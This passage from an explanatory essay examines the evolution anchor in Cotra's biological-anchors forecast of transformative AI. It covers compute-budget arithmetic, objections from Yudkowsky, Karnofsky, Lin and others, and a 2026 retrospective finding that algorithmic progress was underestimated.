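| None of these | Far more than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

(Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, but the two summaries agree on the other weights.)

Cotra included evolution because she expected engineers' designs and training methods to be at least as efficient as natural selection. Ahuja and Schmidt explain that this makes evolution's total computation a soft upper limit on what training should require. The limit is soft because Cotra's weights leave about a 15% chance that 2020 methods would need more than 10^41 FLOP. About 5% comes from the evolution anchor, since half of its 10% weight lies above its central estimate, and the other 10% comes from the last row.

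### What does a 10% weight do to the forecast?

According to the two summaries, Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that the largest project could eventually spend 1% of the output of the world's largest economy, which would grow by 3% a year. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two years, up to a 100,000-fold reduction. If the largest economy starts at $21 trillion, these assumptions give the following results.

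| | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^20 | 10^23 |
| Largest budget | $500 billion | $2 trillion |
| FLOP that the budget buys | 2 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^35 |
| FLOP required, down from 10^41 in 2020 | 3 × 10^36 | 10^36 |
| Shortfall | 15,000 times | 5 times |

The evolution anchor therefore adds almost nothing to the chance of transformative AI by 2050. It gives about a 50% chance by 2100, because Cotra used a wide range of values around 10^41 and the budget covers the lower ones.

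Her complete forecast gave transformative AI a 47% chance by 2050 and a 78% chance by 2100, with a median of 2052. To see what the evolution anchor contributes, we can remove it and share its weight among the other rows in proportion:

chance by 2050 = 47% ÷ 0.9 = 52%

chance by 2100 = (78% − 10% × 50%) ÷ 0.9 = 81%

The change in probability is slightly larger in 2050, but the change in dates is larger later on, because the forecast rises more slowly there. If we draw straight lines between the published figures, removing the anchor moves the median three years earlier, from 2052 to 2049, and moves the year in which the forecast reaches 78% six years earlier, from 2100 to 2094. The anchor has a tenth of the weight but supplies nearly a quarter of the probability that Cotra left for dates after 2100 (5 of 22 percentage points).

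Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. If the other rows share those seven points in proportion to their weights, the chance by 2050 rises from 47% to 51%, and the chance by 2100 from 78% to 80%. His reason makes sense if 10^41 is an estimate of the computation actually required. But if it is an upper limit, evolution's inefficiency makes the limit more likely to hold, because an inefficient process is easier to improve on.

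### Is evolution's total relevant at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, would discard the figure. In his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he recalls someone who, in about 2006, added up the operations performed by all brains before modern humans. This person got roughly 10^43, though Yudkowsky has forgotten the exact number, and concluded that AI would not come soon. Yudkowsky considers Cotra's report a new version of the same mistake.

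Yudkowsky's main argument is an analogy with energy. Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once we can supply a computer with the 20 watts that a brain uses, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they will use computation just as differently, and that comparing them by computation seems reasonable only because we don't know how either turns computation into intelligence.

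He also argues that anyone could have predicted the direction of the error. Rerunning evolution appeals to people who have no idea how to design a mind, and people mostly learn more about that over time. The best known method therefore tends to need less computation as time passes, so 10^43 was much more likely to be too high than too low.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when Cotra wrote her report, replies in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that an upper limit is supposed to be too high, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. He thinks evolution's total computation is relevant because people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He would also take an energy comparison seriously if AI systems improved steadily as they used more power and had reached insect-like abilities at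 about an insect's power consumption, but he thinks computation meets these standards better.

We can estimate how informative an upper limit is. Suppose that in 2020 someone had no idea how much computation human-level AI would take, so they spread their belief evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train GPT-3, and that limit.

| Upper limit (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | Chance that 10^27 FLOP is enough |
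|---|---|---|
| 10^41 | 18 | 22% |
| 10^45 | 22 | 18% |
| 10^60 | 37 | 11% |

Raising the limit from 10^41 to 10^60, the figure for simulating every atom, halves the chance that a training run of today's size would be enough. Yudkowsky is therefore wrong that the total is uninformative, at least for someone who starts out knowing this little. But an error of a few orders of magnitude in the limit hardly matters, and someone with better evidence about AI methods would have little use for the limit. Karnofsky says the report shouldn't persuade people who expect AI soon for other reasons. His median estimate for transformative AI was about 2060, while some people he knew who had read the same report expected it within 15 years.

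The limit also depends on having a method that works. Cotra claimed, in a passage Ahuja and Schmidt quote, that researchers could probably train a transformative model within a few years of trying, using 2020 methods and an amount of computation somewhere between a human lifetime's and evolution's. Yudkowsky doubted this and expected a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain to level off not far beyond GPT-3. Later models have gone well beyond GPT-3, which favours Cotra and Karnofsky. But developers have also changed how they train models and let them compute for longer before answering, so this isn't a clean test of Yudkowsky's prediction.

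Jennifer Lin, who also pointed out the missing environment in her review, raises the related objection that natural selection could vary brains in ways engineers can't yet describe. For example, brains have many feedback connections and their structure changes during life, whereas the structure of a 2020 network was fixed before training. If none of the networks engineers can build would work as a mind, training them with 10^41 FLOP won't produce one.

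Lin suggests estimating how many designs evolution could have explored, then asking how much computation various search methods would need. Testing every design would give an upper limit too high to be useful. Even 100 yes-or-no choices make about 10^30 designs, and if testing each took 10^24 FLOP, roughly what a human brain performs while growing up, the total would be about 10^54 FLOP. Natural selection found human brains without testing every design, so the computation needed is probably far lower, but nobody knows how to calculate it. Lin's objection is a good reason to call the limit soft, but we can't get a better number from it.

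Lin and Yudkowsky both expect human-level AI to need new kinds of methods, but they draw opposite conclusions about timing. Lin can imagine the necessary breakthroughs taking much longer than 30 years. Yudkowsky thinks researchers will find a route that needs less computation well before the known one becomes feasible. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a reply by Carl Shulman and another commenter, who say that researchers have usually found the best algorithms for a given amount of computation soon after that much computation became available. If that continues, a forecast based mainly on computation is more reasonable than either Lin or Yudkowsky thinks.

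Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues that evolution is a poor analogy for how people will build such systems. If people write the learning method themselves, they do the work that natural selection did, and training corresponds to one animal's lifetime. This would favour the lifetime anchor over the evolution anchor. But children inherit brains that are already good at learning, and engineers may need many large experiments to find an equally good method. The computation for those experiments would fall somewhere between the two anchors. Karnofsky's upper limit still holds under Byrnes's objection, because it requires only that engineers do no worse than evolution did.

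Astral Codex Ten's retrospective describes a different criticism from the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, who thought Cotra's model was little more than an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. He was largely right about the evolution anchor. If the price of computation had stayed at its 2020 level, the model's $2 trillion budget for 2100 would buy 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about five million times too little to reach the anchor. In 2022, Alexander tried slower price declines and lower spending, along with other changes. The overall median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but the evolution anchor then implied that AI probably wouldn't arrive this century.

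Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that a model can still calculate something useful from them. This defence works better for the anchors with lower compute requirements, because they need fewer decades of falling prices than the roughly fifty years the evolution anchor needs.

### Which part of the forecast was wrong?

In 2026, Alexander looked back at the forecast. He thinks a median in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and says most current expectations fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. This only compares forecasts with each other, since there is no agreement that human-level AI exists yet. In 2022, Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040.

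The retrospective relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared measured trends with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023. Both had expected effective computation, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the data showed 10.7-fold growth. They were close on spending and on the price of computation, but left out the trend towards longer training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year when it was about 200%. This error alone explains a factor of 2.3 of the threefold difference in growth.

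Cotra had based her rate mainly on image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers cut the computation needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet by a factor of 44, halving it about every 16 months. She slowed this to a halving every two or three years, because a transformative task seemed harder to improve on than a narrow benchmark. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction. She had warned that she spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model.

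Getting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to an effective 10^41 takes 32 years at a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, and a little over 17 at 10.7-fold. The growth rate therefore matters more than even a large error in an anchor. Using the retrospective's figure for evolution, 10^45 FLOP instead of Cotra's 10^41, would add less than four years at the faster rate.

Alexander also finds that the anchors made little difference to the median. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and the median barely changes if he keeps only the anchor he considers most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the predicted date became 2030.

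Several critics had noticed that the estimate of algorithmic progress was weak. Nostalgebraist remarked in passing that it rested on a single paper about image classifiers. With two more years of data, Hobbhahn correctly guessed that progress would be faster than estimated. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such uncertain quantities. Yudkowsky had argued that nobody could chart how quickly knowledge reduces the computation required, and this was the trend that Cotra got most wrong. He had also expected a new kind of method to overturn the calculation, but Alexander thinks that hasn't happened.

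### What do current systems show?

The largest models now take about 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP to train. Cotra's anchors are based on 2020 algorithms, so a comparison should adjust for six years of progress. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, 10^27 FLOP today is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020. This exceeds her central estimate for the lifetime anchor but is less than a hundredth of her central estimate for the short-horizon anchor.

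Developers have so far tested only the lowest anchor. If we decide that it has failed, because no model has yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's, we have to divide its 5% among the other anchors. The evolution anchor's share would then rise from 10% to 10.5%.

The models' abilities are better evidence against needing 10^41 FLOP. They hold conversations, write software and solve difficult mathematical problems after training that used at most a hundred-trillionth of evolution's total computation. Alexander also cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that models have progressed from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take hours. Some missing ability could still take far more computation than the others did, but each new ability that models acquire makes that less likely.

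These results are much weaker evidence about a rerun of evolution, because the models learned from human writing. The brains of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived performed about 10^35 FLOP, a hundred million times as much as the largest training run. Only a small part of that thinking went into anything a model was trained on, but the model's training total excludes all of it, along with the evolution of those brains.

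If developers reach human-level AI with 10^28 or 10^30 FLOP, Cotra's upper limit will have been correct, with at least 11 orders of magnitude to spare, but we still won't know how much computation a search without human data would have needed.
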